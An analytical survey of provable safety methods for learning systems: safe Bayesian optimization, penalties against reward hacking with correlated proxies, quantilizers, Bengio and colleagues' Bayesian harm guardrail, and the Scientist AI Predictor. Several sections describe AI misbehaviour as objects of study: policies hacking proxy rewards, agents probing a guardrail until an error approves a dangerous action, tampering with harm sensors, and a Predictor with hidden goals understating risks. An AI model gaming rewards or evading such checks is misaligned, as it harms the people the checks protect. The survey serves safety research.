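LoSBO involves two tradeoffs. Its limit on the error excludes normally distributed noise, which can be arbitrarily large, whereas SafeOpt's theorem allows it. There is also a proof that SafeOpt eventually finds nearly the best setting it can safely reach, but that proof doesn't carry over to LoSBO. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO explores badly on some unusual functions, although they did not come across one.

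### The case for a fixed multiplier

Many researchers still use a constant multiplier. In *No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints*, Losalka and Scarlett (2024) prove their theorems for valid multipliers but set the multiplier to 3 in every experiment. They say that this is common and that the theoretical values "tend to be overly cautious". In one experiment, a simulated clinical trial of two drugs whose toxicity rises with the dose, the program had to find the most effective combination below a toxicity limit, and it did not try any unsafe doses.

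The table partly supports this defence, since the derived multiplier prevented every violation but also stopped many runs that could have gone ahead safely. Reported successes on real robots, which Fiedler and colleagues acknowledge, also support using a constant multiplier.

However, small experiments can miss failure rates like those Fiedler and colleagues found. Losalka and Scarlett repeated each experiment five times, and a method that fails in 4 per cent of runs has about an 82 per cent chance of completing five without a failure. Their program also re-estimated the kernel's length scales from the data as it ran. Berkenkamp and colleagues had avoided this because the re-estimated model's range may no longer contain the true function.

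Fiedler and colleagues give the more basic reply that SafeOpt is meant for situations in which every trial must be safe, so the multiplier cannot be chosen by trial and error. An engineer who tries a multiplier of 2, sees a crash and switches to 3 has already had the accident that the method was supposed to prevent. Experience with earlier machines helps only if the next machine has a similar function, and the 100 test functions differ so much that this is risky to assume.

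This reply is convincing for a brain implant, but less so for a sturdy robot that can fall over without damage. Fiedler and colleagues describe SafeOpt with a fixed multiplier as a "cautious" method that makes violations less likely, and they note that where a few crashes are acceptable, methods designed to allow them may find better settings.

### Guaranteeing a rate of violations

If some violations are acceptable, a program can adjust the multiplier in response to them. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) does this with a method called SAFE-BOCP. The user chooses the largest acceptable share of unsafe trials, such as 30 per cent, and the method keeps the share at or below that level without any assumption about the norm, the kernel or the slope of the safety function.

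The multiplier grows with a running count that rises after an unsafe trial and falls after a safe one. When the count reaches 1, the multiplier becomes infinite, and the program may try only the settings that the user supplied as safe at the start. These trials are all safe, so the count falls until exploration can resume.

For a run of 50 trials with a target of 30 per cent and one of the update rates that Zhang and colleagues used, an unsafe trial raises the count by about 1.45 and a safe one lowers it by 0.55. If the count starts at 0 and the first trial is unsafe, the program must return to a safe starting setting for the second. The multiplier is then about 1.6 for the third trial, 0.45 for the fourth if the third was safe, and 0 for the fifth if the fourth was safe too. At 0, the program will try a setting that the model gives an even chance of being unsafe. A long series of safe trials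 therefore leads the method to try riskier settings, and it may use up many of its permitted violations.

The guarantee is also of little use when the target violation rate is very low. In a run of 20 trials, a target below 5 per cent permits no violations. Without assumptions about the function, the only way to guarantee that is to stay with the initial settings.

Noisy measurements cannot show with certainty which trials were unsafe. Zhang and colleagues therefore count a trial as unsafe unless its measurement exceeds 0 by some margin. The margin depends on a limit on how often large errors occur, so this version does need an assumption about the noise, and its guarantee has a failure allowance.

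In the simulations, SafeOpt with a correct kernel and a large enough B had no violations and reached about 83 per cent of the best possible result. SAFE-BOCP, with a target of at most 10 per cent unsafe trials (2 in 20), reached 84.5 per cent, a small gain for the added risk. With the wrong kernel, SafeOpt's violation rate rose above 10 per cent, while SAFE-BOCP stayed within its target. SAFE-BOCP is thus most useful when the user doubts the model and can tolerate a known number of failures.

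Zhang and colleagues also applied both methods to film recommendations, where a film counts as unsafe if the viewer rates it below 4 out of 5. Nobody could calculate the norm of a viewer's taste, so they set B to 3 for SafeOpt. The derived formula therefore contains a tuned constant, and the proof fails if the true norm exceeds 3. A fixed rate of violations suits this task because a disappointing film does little harm. It would be a poor guarantee for a drone, because the method counts a slight breach of the safety threshold and a crash as one violation each.

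## A penalty that provably limits reward hacking

The guarantees so far assume that the designer's reward or safety score measures the right thing, but often it is only a stand-in. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give the example of a traffic simulator in which a program controls a few cars among human drivers. The designer wants short commutes but rewards the program for the average speed of all vehicles. A program that maximises this reward keeps a car stopped on the on-ramp. Traffic on the highway speeds up, which raises the average, but the drivers behind the stopped car never arrive.

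Laidlaw and colleagues call this *reward hacking* and prove that a certain penalty prevents it. Their proof also gives the strength of the penalty, which depends on how closely the stand-in tracks the real goal. In their experiments, they kept the form of the penalty but chose its strength by trial and error.

### Proxies, base policies and occupancy

The *true reward* is what the designer wants, and the *proxy reward* is what the program receives. Laidlaw and colleagues compare the two on a *base policy*, an existing policy that behaves tolerably, such as a model of human driving. They count a reward as a proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is positive over the states and actions that the base policy visits. (This r is not PPO's probability ratio, which is also written r.) Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

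This definition lets the proxy be arbitrarily wrong in states the base policy never visits. Human drivers rarely stop permanently on an on-ramp, so average speed can be a reasonable proxy in ordinary traffic and a terrible one when the ramp is blocked. An earlier definition required proxies that could not be hacked at all, and only rescaled copies of the true reward meet that requirement.

A policy's *occupancy measure*, μ, is the share of its time that it spends in each combination of state and action, with later steps discounted. The *chi-squared divergence* compares two occupancy measures:

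$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\left(\mu_{new}(s,a) - \mu_{base}(s,a)\right)^2}{\mu_{base}(s,a)}$$

Suppose the base policy spends half its time in a certain set of situations. If the new policy spends twice as much time in each of them and none elsewhere, the divergence is 1. The divergence is infinite if the new policy does anything that the base policy never does.

### The theorem and its coefficient

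Let J be the average reward over a policy's occupancy measure, and let σ be the standard deviation of a reward over the base policy's occupancy measure. Theorem 5.1 of *Correlated Proxies* then says

$$\frac{J_{true}(\pi) - J_{true}(\pi_{base})}{\sigma_{true}} \geq \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J_{proxy}(\pi) - J_{proxy}(\pi_{base})}{\sigma_{proxy}} - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}\right)$$

The proof rescales both rewards to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy. It then defines the error as the proxy minus r times the true reward. Under the base policy, the error has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 − r². A new policy can change that average only by visiting situations in different proportions, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the change to the error's standard deviation times the square root of the divergence. The rest of the proxy's gain is r times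 the gain in true reward.

Training cannot use the true reward, but it can maximise the right-hand side. Multiplying by rσ_proxy and dropping the constant terms leaves

$$J_{proxy}(\pi) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma_{proxy}\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

As in TRPO's proof, keeping the base policy is always an option, so the chosen policy's true reward cannot be lower than the base policy's. The derived constant, λ, is far milder than TRPO's because it never exceeds one standard deviation of the proxy.

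With a correlation of 0.6, the square root of 1 − r² is 0.8, so λ is 0.8σ. If the policy with a divergence of 1 raises the proxy by 0.9 standard deviations, the true reward rises by at least (0.9 − 0.8)/0.6, or about 0.17 standard deviations. If it raises the proxy by only 0.5, the bound is −0.5. The true reward might then fall by as much as half a standard deviation, so the guaranteed procedure would keep the base policy instead.

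A policy's proxy gain, in standard deviations, cannot exceed the square root of its divergence from the base policy. At a correlation of 0.6, the theorem therefore guarantees an improvement only for policies that achieve more than 80 per cent of the largest gain possible at their divergence. At a correlation of 0.3, they need more than 95 per cent. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any correlation below 1 there are environments where a better policy exists but the bound never rises above 0. The procedure is still safe in those environments, but the bound gives no reason to leave the base policy.

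Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, sharpen the bound by calculating the worst true reward that has the given correlation with the proxy. In the two examples above, the guaranteed gain rises from 0.17 to 0.19 and the largest possible loss shrinks from 0.5 to 0.39. But the two bounds cross 0 at the same point, so the sharper one guarantees improvement for exactly the same policies as the old one.

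### Why a penalty on actions gives no such bound

Developers who train language models on human preferences usually add a KL penalty. It compares the new and base policies' probabilities for each action and averages the result over the states that the new policy visits. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that such a penalty cannot rule out reward hacking in general. Their result covers a family of divergences, including KL and chi-squared, and any increasing function of the average. For each such penalty, they can construct an environment where some policy improves the penalised objective but earns less true reward than the base policy.

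For example, a robot might choose between two corridors at the start of a 1,000-step episode. The base policy goes left 999 times out of 1,000. The new policy always goes right, then acts exactly as the base policy would in that corridor. The KL divergence between the two policies' action distributions is 6.9 at the first step and 0 at every other step, so it averages 0.007. Yet the robot now spends almost all its time somewhere the base policy hardly ever goes, and the chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures is close to 1,000. A longer episode would shrink the average penalty on actions further without reducing the harm.

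The same thing can happen gradually. In a simulator of diabetes patients, the proxy rewards a policy for saving money on insulin. If the policy gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, its action probabilities barely change, but the patient's glucose can drift far outside the healthy range.

Chatbots that answer a single question are an exception. The prompt is the state, the whole answer is the action, and the episode ends after that answer. The policy doesn't influence which prompts arrive, so comparing action probabilities gives the same divergence as comparing occupancy measures. This stops being true once an answer affects what the model sees next, as in a longer conversation or a task with software tools. Developers now train many language models for such tasks, so the exception applies less often in practice than it did in 2024.

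### Chi-squared against KL

Even for single answers, the two divergences differ greatly on rare events. Suppose the base policy gives one kind of answer once in a million times, and the new policy gives it 1 per cent of the time. The KL divergence is only about 0.08, while the chi-squared divergence is about 100 and its square root is about 10.

Whether the KL penalty is too weak depends on how highly the proxy can score rare answers. If the scores follow a normal distribution, one-in-a-million answers score about 5 standard deviations above the average, and a model that gives them 1 per cent of the time raises its average score by only 0.05 standard deviations. But under another distribution, those answers could score 1,000 standard deviations above the average, and the same change would raise the model's average by 10. The chi-squared penalty is large enough even for that worst case.

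Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) formalize this difference as a theorem in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, with extreme errors much more common than under a normal distribution, some policies earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward under a KL penalty while being no more useful than the base policy. If the errors are light-tailed, the KL penalty works, and loosening it allows arbitrarily high true utility. They searched for extreme scores in existing reward models and found results consistent with light tails. This gives some support to current practice, but they warn that future sources of reward may be different.

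The chi-squared theorem assumes nothing about tails except that the standard deviation is finite. Someone still has to estimate that standard deviation, which is hard when the tail is heavy. In the example, a sample of 100,000 answers from the base policy has a 90 per cent chance of containing none of the one-in-a-million answers that determine σ.

Audrey Huang and colleagues arrived at the chi-squared divergence differently in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024), by studying learning from a fixed set of human preferences. They bound how far the learned policy can fall short of any better one. Both the bound and the penalty coefficient that makes it tightest depend on coverage, which is roughly how much more often the better policy gives its answers than the base policy does. A user who does not yet know the better policy has to guess its coverage, just as a user of Laidlaw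 and colleagues' theorem has to find r.

### Quantilizers

A chi-squared limit still constrains an average, so it can let a rare outcome become much more common. *Quantilizers*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limit the probability of each outcome directly. A quantilizer ranks the base policy's actions by proxy reward and picks at random from the top share q, instead of always taking the highest-ranked action. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines the new probabilities by dividing the base probability of each option above the cut-off by q and setting the rest to 0.

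No action can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base policy. With q at 0.1, a disaster that the base policy causes once in 10,000 choices happens at most once in 1,000. This quantilizer has a chi-squared divergence of 9 from the base policy, but a policy constrained only by a divergence limit of 9 could cause the same disaster in about 3 per cent of choices.

The guarantee holds even if the proxy and true reward are uncorrelated, but it needs a base policy whose rare mistakes would still be tolerable if they became up to 1/q times as likely. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents, compares the method to taking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple, and then asks where trusted distributions come from. The factor also compounds over repeated choices, so a program that quantilizes separately at each of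 ten steps, with q at 0.5, can make a sequence of actions 1,024 times as likely as it is under the base policy.

The proof also does not specify q. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the idea to agents whose reward signal is sometimes false, but it takes the cut-off as given and leaves open whether an agent could set its own. A low cut-off hurts performance when the base policy is mediocre. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that optimising less strongly would restrict an agent's planning too much to be a worthwhile safety measure.

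### What the program estimates

Laidlaw and colleagues' program, *ORPO*, trains a policy with PPO on the proxy reward minus the penalty. Nobody can calculate an occupancy measure exactly outside small examples, so ORPO trains a second network, the *discriminator*, to distinguish the new policy's states and actions from the base policy's. A perfectly trained discriminator outputs the logarithm of the ratio between the two occupancies. The chi-squared penalty uses the ratio itself, so the output has to be exponentiated, and an output that is too low by 1 makes the estimated ratio too small by a factor of 2.7.

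These exponentials can become enormous, so the program caps the penalty at each step and ignores the top and bottom 1 per cent of values when it estimates the overall divergence. The penalty in the theorem has no cap, and a large enough proxy reward can outweigh a capped one. In tests, raising or lowering the cap tenfold changed little, but removing it caused numerical errors that stopped the training.

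The discriminator tracked the exact ratio well in a check on the glucose simulator. But Liu and colleagues found that ORPO updated it too few times per round, and that the resulting policies visited some situations the base policy never visits. The theorem does not cover such policies. Training the discriminator longer greatly reduced these visits. Liu and colleagues also bound the error of a well-trained discriminator, but the bound shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

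For language models, the program uses the answers' probabilities instead of a discriminator to calculate the divergence, and it penalises the divergence itself rather than its square root.

### The coefficients in the experiments

Laidlaw and colleagues tried coefficients from 1σ down to 0.01σ, and down to 0.0001σ for language models. By the formula, 0.01σ is strong enough only if the correlation is at least 0.99995, and 0.0001σ only if it is at least 0.999999995. They reported results for the coefficient that gave the highest true reward. Liu and colleagues point out that a real user cannot choose the coefficient this way, because the true reward is unknown during training.

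The best-performing values were less extreme than the ends of the range. In all four environments without a language model, the best chi-squared penalty on occupancy had a coefficient of 0.2σ. The theorem covers that value if the correlation is at least 0.98, meaning the proxy accounts for at least 96 per cent of the variation in true reward. Plots in *Correlated Proxies* show a correlation in every environment, but a correlation this high would be surprising for proxies such as average speed or the cost of insulin.

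Liu and colleagues trained their own method with assumed correlations between 0.3 and 0.9, for which Laidlaw and colleagues' formula prescribes coefficients of 0.95σ to 0.44σ. Liu and colleagues tuned these correlations too, keeping the value that gave the best worst-case return in each environment, so the values don't measure how closely the proxy and the true reward agree.

For language models the best coefficient was 0.001σ, which would require a correlation of 0.9999995. No one would expect that from these two reward models, since one has over 100 times as many parameters as the other. But the comparison is unfair because the penalty used in the experiment omits the square root. When the divergence is 10,000, increasing its square root by one adds about 200 times the coefficient to the penalty, which is 0.2σ again. The penalty's effective strength therefore depends on how far the model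 has moved, so it doesn't correspond to any single correlation.

The largest coefficient, 1σ, provides a check on the rest of the program. At this value the penalty is at least as large as any possible proxy gain, whatever the correlation, so an exact procedure would keep the base policy. But on the glucose task, the program with a penalty on states and actions ended with a true reward of −113,000, compared with −73,000 for the base policy. On the traffic task it ended clearly above the base policy. Neither result can come from the objective in the theorem, so the estimated divergence or PPO's imperfect optimisation must have moved the policy.

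### Results in five environments

Two other environments are a pandemic simulator, where the policy sets the level of lockdown and the proxy omits the political cost, and a small grid world, where a robot waters tomatoes but standing in a sprinkler makes them all look watered. For the language model, Laidlaw and colleagues used a reward model with 70 million parameters as the proxy and one with 8 billion as the "true" reward.

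The table shows the median true reward over five runs with the best coefficient for each penalty. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Penalty | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| Chi-squared, states | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
| Chi-squared, states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
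| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| KL, states | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
| KL, states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| None | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| *Base policy* | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |

Without a penalty, every policy hacked its proxy. Penalising occupancy worked better than penalising actions in all four environments where the two differ. On the pandemic and glucose tasks, penalising actions left the policy roughly unchanged, as one might expect from the theorem about action penalties.

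The choice between chi-squared and KL mattered less. KL did better in 5 of the 13 direct comparisons, including the one that contained the best pandemic result. Chi-squared did better in every comparison for states and actions together, but the margin was wide only in the tomato task.

Medians can hide failures, however. The KL penalty on states has a median of −1.34 on the traffic task, but the standard deviation across its runs is 22.6, about what one hacked run in five would produce. For the language model, Laidlaw and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to compare the trained models' answers with the base policy's. The median win rate was 52.8 per cent with chi-squared and 51.5 per cent with KL, but one of the five KL runs won only 12 per cent of its comparisons, while the worst chi-squared run won 52 per cent.

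The language-model results are also weaker evidence about reward hacking than the others because the "true" reward is itself a proxy for human judgement. Laidlaw and colleagues found that a policy could hack this reward too, so they did not train a policy on it as a reference.

### Which parts of the coefficient still matter

The experiments support one of the derived coefficient's two factors, the proxy's standard deviation σ. Although σ differs by a factor of 400 between the traffic and pandemic tasks, the best chi-squared coefficient was 0.2σ on all four tasks without a language model. The best KL coefficients on the same tasks ranged from 0.3σ to 1.6σ. Someone with a new proxy can measure σ by running the base policy, so the theorem gives at least a sensible unit for the penalty.

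Laidlaw and colleagues chose the coefficient by true reward, which left out the other factor, the square root of 1 − r². Measuring r requires true rewards for at least a sample of the base policy's behaviour, although Laidlaw said in a talk, *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, that access to the reference policy is enough to optimise the bound, which contains r. Collecting such a sample may be feasible. If experts scored 100 randomly chosen situations and found a correlation of 0.6, the usual 95 per cent interval would run from about 0.46 to 0.71, and the coefficient would lie between 0.70σ and 0.89σ. Nobody has a comparable way to measure the norm in safe Bayesian optimization.

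A larger coefficient would have reduced the true reward surprisingly little. At 0.5σ, which is enough for any correlation above 0.87, the best version of the chi-squared penalty on each task still clearly beat the base policy. The true reward fell from −1,150 to −1,380 for traffic, from −10.7 to −10.8 for the pandemic, from −47,500 to −50,900 for glucose and from 9.2 to 8.6 for the tomatoes.

A coefficient that is too small is more dangerous. On the traffic task, halving it from 0.2σ to 0.1σ still gave a good median true reward of −1,350, but the spread between runs suggests that two of the five hacked the proxy. Halving it again made the median run fail as well, with a true reward of −54,350. A user who cannot see the true reward would not notice either change, because the proxy reward stays high when it is hacked.

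The form of the penalty thus still guides design, most clearly in the choice to penalise occupancy instead of actions, but its constant does not. With the language model, chi-squared was also less sensitive than KL to a poor choice of constant. It beat the base policy at every setting tested from 0.0008 to 0.08, whereas KL did so at only two neighbouring settings. The guarantee would require a measured correlation, a coefficient set to match it, and a reliable estimate of the divergence in situations that the base policy rarely visits. That estimate is the hardest of the three to obtain because those situations supply the least data.

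## A Bayesian guardrail on the probability of harm

SafeOpt checks each setting against a statistical model before trying it. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar check for the actions of any AI agent. Its *guardrail* weights many possible theories of how the world works by the evidence for each. It blocks an action if any sufficiently plausible theory predicts too high a probability of harm.

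They introduce the idea with a committee of wise people whose theories fit the available data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. Suppose 90 of the 100 members put the probability that an action causes harm at 1 per cent, and the other ten put it at 50 per cent. The average is about 6 per cent, so a guardrail that blocks actions when the average exceeds 10 per cent would allow this one. But if one of the ten is right, the true risk is 50 per cent. Using the highest estimate avoids this mistake, because it is never lower than the correct member's estimate.

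In a large enough set of theories, however, at least one will always predict harm. The guardrail therefore excludes theories that the evidence has made implausible, and its guarantee depends on the rule for excluding them.

### Two bounds on harm

The guardrail starts with a *prior*, which gives each theory a weight before any evidence arrives. After each observation, the program multiplies each theory's weight by the probability the theory gave to that observation, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The rescaled weights are the *posterior*. For example, if two theories start with equal weights and give an observation probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their posterior weights are 0.9 and 0.1.

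Proposition 3.3 of the paper applies to independent observations from a fixed source, such as repeated rolls of the same die. The guardrail multiplies each theory's weight by the probability of harm that theory predicts, then uses the probability from the theory with the largest product. After enough observations, this estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm, because the true theory eventually has the largest weight and another theory can have a larger product only by predicting a higher probability of harm.

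The proposition gives no bound on how many observations are needed, and with too few the estimate can be far too low. Suppose the true theory has a weight of 0.1 and predicts harm with probability 0.9, while a false theory has a weight of 0.9 and predicts harm with probability 0.2. The false theory has the larger product of weight and harm probability (0.18 versus 0.09), so the guardrail uses its estimate of 0.2 when the true probability is 0.9.

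Most agents also violate the independence assumption, because their actions affect what they observe next. Proposition 4.5 does without it. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a certain fraction, the *plausibility cutoff*, of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. With weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02 and a cutoff of 0.1, it keeps the first two theories. The third would need a weight of 0.098. The proposition requires that

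$$\text{plausibility cutoff} < \text{failure allowance} \times \text{prior weight of the true theory}$$

Then, except with a probability no larger than the failure allowance, the following holds at every step and for every action:

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{true theory}) \leq \max_{\text{theories kept}} P(\text{harm} \mid \text{theory})$$

The proof shows that evidence rarely counts heavily against the true theory. Because the true theory generates the data, the inverse of its weight does not increase on average as observations arrive. A 1939 inequality by Jean Ville then implies that this inverse has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times its initial value. There is thus at least a 95 per cent chance that the true theory's weight never falls below a twentieth of its prior weight, in which case a cutoff below that level always keeps the true theory.

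Both propositions assume that the true theory is among those considered and has a positive prior weight. Proposition 4.5 also requires the user to know that weight, or a lower limit on it, to set the cutoff.

Bengio and colleagues use a coin to show what can happen if the true theory is missing. Suppose the coin is fair, but the program considers only two theories, that it lands heads 90 per cent or 10 per cent of the time. The posterior never settles, because the first theory has more than 6,000 times the weight of the second whenever heads lead by four, and the reverse is true whenever tails lead by four. If heads stood for a safe outcome, a guardrail with a cutoff of 0.001 would at times put the risk at 10 per cent when it was really 50 per cent.

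### What the cutoff requires

With 1,024 equally likely theories and a failure allowance of 5 per cent, the cutoff must be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. The guardrail then drops a theory only after the evidence has reduced its weight to less than about a twentieth of its starting value.

Richer sets of theories need far smaller cutoffs. A common prior halves a theory's weight for each extra bit needed to describe it. If the true theory takes 1,000 bits, its prior weight is about 10^-301, and the cutoff must be below about 5 × 10^-303. A false 100-bit theory that predicts disaster would then block actions until the evidence reduced its weight by a factor of about 2^904.

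A better proof could not remove this problem in general, because Bengio and colleagues construct cases in which the true theory's weight falls almost as low, and almost as often, as the proof allows. They also prove a bound that needs no cutoff. It multiplies each theory's weight by the harm it predicts, then divides the result by the product of the failure allowance and the true theory's prior weight. With 1,024 theories, that division amounts to multiplying by 20,480. A single theory with a weight of 0.01 that predicts a 10 per cent risk would raise the bound to about 20, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

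### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a *bandit*, a decision problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, with unknown rewards. Their bandit has 10 arms, each with its own combination of ten features that the agent can see. An arm's average reward is the number of its features that appear on a hidden list. The 2^10 possible lists give 1,024 equally likely theories.

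Each reward also includes random noise. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The agent favours arms with high expected rewards, so it tends to choose the most dangerous ones. The setup imitates situations in which a user's goal, such as profit, conflicts with safety. An episode also ends after 25 steps or if the guardrail rejects every arm. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each guardrail at several harm thresholds.

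With a plausibility cutoff close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. Before there is any evidence, the guardrail's check must include the theory that every feature adds reward, under which most arms look dangerous. If the guardrail rejects every arm, the agent never collects the evidence that would refute that theory. SafeOpt avoids this problem by starting from a setting known to be safe.

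With a cutoff close to 1, the guardrail rejected few actions and the agent often died. At exactly 1, it takes the maximum over only the most probable theory, so it can be less cautious than an average over all theories. With intermediate cutoffs, it performed much like a guardrail that uses the posterior average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward, and sometimes the opposite.

In this experiment, the theorem guarantees nothing for cutoffs above 1/1,024 (about 0.001). A cutoff of 0.1, for example, would keep only 10 of the 1,024 equally weighted theories at the first step, and an arbitrary tie-breaking rule would choose which 10. The settings that let the agent earn a reasonable reward were therefore probably tuned constants that the theorem does not cover.

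In a separate test with random actions and no explosions, the larger cutoffs gave estimates at least as high as the true risk much more often than the theorem guaranteed. But for actions with a true risk of 50 per cent, the guardrail with a large cutoff usually underestimated the risk. The good overall figure came from less dangerous actions, so someone who tuned the cutoff by that figure could easily choose a value that fails on the actions the guardrail is supposed to stop.

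The experiment shows that a strict maximum can make an agent useless, and that a simple average can do about as well as a loosened maximum. However, the conditions favoured the average, because the researchers drew the hidden list from the same distribution that the guardrail used as its prior. This made the average well calibrated: of the actions it rated at 10 per cent risk, about 10 per cent would cause an explosion. A wrong prior would remove this advantage, and the main reason to use a maximum is to protect against a misleading average. The program could also calculate the posterior exactly, and the agent did not try to deceive it. The results are therefore weak evidence of how either guardrail would cope with a capable agent in the real world.

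Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many deaths when its harm threshold was 10 per cent. If each of 25 actions carries that risk, the chance of an explosion is 93 per cent. Keeping the risk over an episode of that length to 1 per cent would require a threshold of about 0.04 per cent for each action.

### From exact posteriors to neural networks

In a 2024 forum post about the paper, co-author Matt MacDermott anticipated the objection that obtaining the posterior is the hard part, and agreed with it. The post describes the aim as "a safety case involving proofs" rather than a formal proof of safety.

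The paper lists six open problems, beginning with overcaution. One suggestion is to let the agent learn from a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour, which might get it past the initial refusals in the bandit experiment. Some overcaution may be unavoidable. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that when no algorithm can decide whether an output breaks a policy, a guard that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permissible ones. The proof doesn't establish how often a practical guard would block permissible outputs.

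Three further problems concern computation. Nobody can list every theory of the world, calculate its posterior weight and search for the most worrying plausible one before each action. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to estimate the weights and propose cautious theories. They also suggest working with partial explanations, much as people can imagine what might go wrong even though they lack a complete theory. The fifth problem is to turn a rule written in ordinary language into an event whose probability a program can estimate.

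The last problem, approximation error, affects the guarantee most directly. A network that rounds a theory's weight from 0.0001 down to 0 makes a tiny error by most standards, but it may have discarded the true theory. The paper notes that finding the set of plausible theories is much harder than approximating the posterior alone.

An agent may also learn to exploit the network's errors, a form of reward hacking in which the harm estimate is the proxy. If the guardrail wrongly approves one dangerous action in 10,000, an agent that tries 10,000 independent dangerous proposals has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one approved. The proof does not rule this out, because it assumes exact probabilities.

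The guardrail offers some help against an agent that tampers with the records of harm. One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another when a sensor *reports* harm. While the sensor works, both fit the data equally well, so a low enough cutoff will very probably keep both. If the theory about harm itself counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper. But if an attempt succeeds, later data will favour the theory about the sensor's reports.

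### Scientist AI

Two years later, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) addressed the risk that the estimator itself might be untrustworthy. It describes a design called *Scientist AI*. The central part, the Predictor, is a neural network that estimates the probability that a given statement is true. LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded, is developing the design.

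The main concern is that a Predictor with hidden goals might deliberately understate risks to get a harmful plan past the guardrail. The design is meant to prevent such goals from arising. Its training data present most text as a claim that someone made, so that the Predictor learns to explain what people say instead of imitating them. Training must also be *consequence-invariant*, meaning it never favours a Predictor because of the effects of its answers on the world.

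Before releasing an answer, the system uses the Predictor to estimate how likely a specified harm is if it releases the answer and if it withholds it. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance that they would, but also a 30 per cent chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the system withholds the prediction.

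The 2024 theorem requires the guardrail to use the *maximum* probability of harm predicted by any plausible theory. The Predictor approximates the posterior *average*, so the new guardrail resembles the averaging one in the bandit experiment. A theory with a weight of 1 per cent that predicts harm with probability 0.5 adds only half a percentage point to the Predictor's estimate. The new design relies on a cautious threshold to make up for this.

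### What the Scientist AI theorem bounds

The new theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. The definition of "dangerous" uses *log-odds*, the logarithm of the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen. A Predictor is dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a chosen limit, A_safe, compared with never answering. The theorem states that

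$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous Predictor}) \leq C_{bad} \times R_{shell}$$

To define these numbers, Bengio and colleagues group possible Predictors by their training loss, which measures how far they are from the posterior. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group when the networks have random initial values. Training can multiply the share within a group by at most C_bad. If at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous at first and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the final probability is at most one in a million.

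The proof takes only a few lines because most of the argument is built into the definitions. It assumes that C_bad is finite, but the bound is vacuous unless C_bad is also smaller than 1/R_shell. The case for safety therefore depends on arguments that C_bad and R_shell are both small.

For R_shell, the argument is that serious harm usually requires many coordinated errors. In one example, a chatbot can seriously harm 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approves 100 replies to each of them. If 1 per cent of the Predictors in a group make each error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 10^-20,000. Bengio and colleagues say that the calculation is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

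But the tiny number comes entirely from assuming that the errors are independent, and a neural network's errors can easily have a common cause. If a single mistaken belief (for example, that flattery never harms anyone) caused all 10,000 errors, the share could be as high as 1 per cent. The paper's appendix acknowledges that dangerous Predictors may be much more common if the training loss barely penalises the relevant errors.

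The argument about C_bad relies on consequence-invariance. If nothing in training rewards harmful outcomes, training can favour dangerous Predictors only by accident. This is a good reason to expect a smaller C_bad than with ordinary reinforcement learning, but it isn't enough to estimate its value. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither C_bad nor R_shell can be computed directly in practice. Testers could disprove a proposed value of R_shell by finding many dangerous Predictors with similar losses, but an unsuccessful search would not confirm it. Simple random sampling won't help much either, because a network with random initial values almost never has a loss as low as a trained network's.

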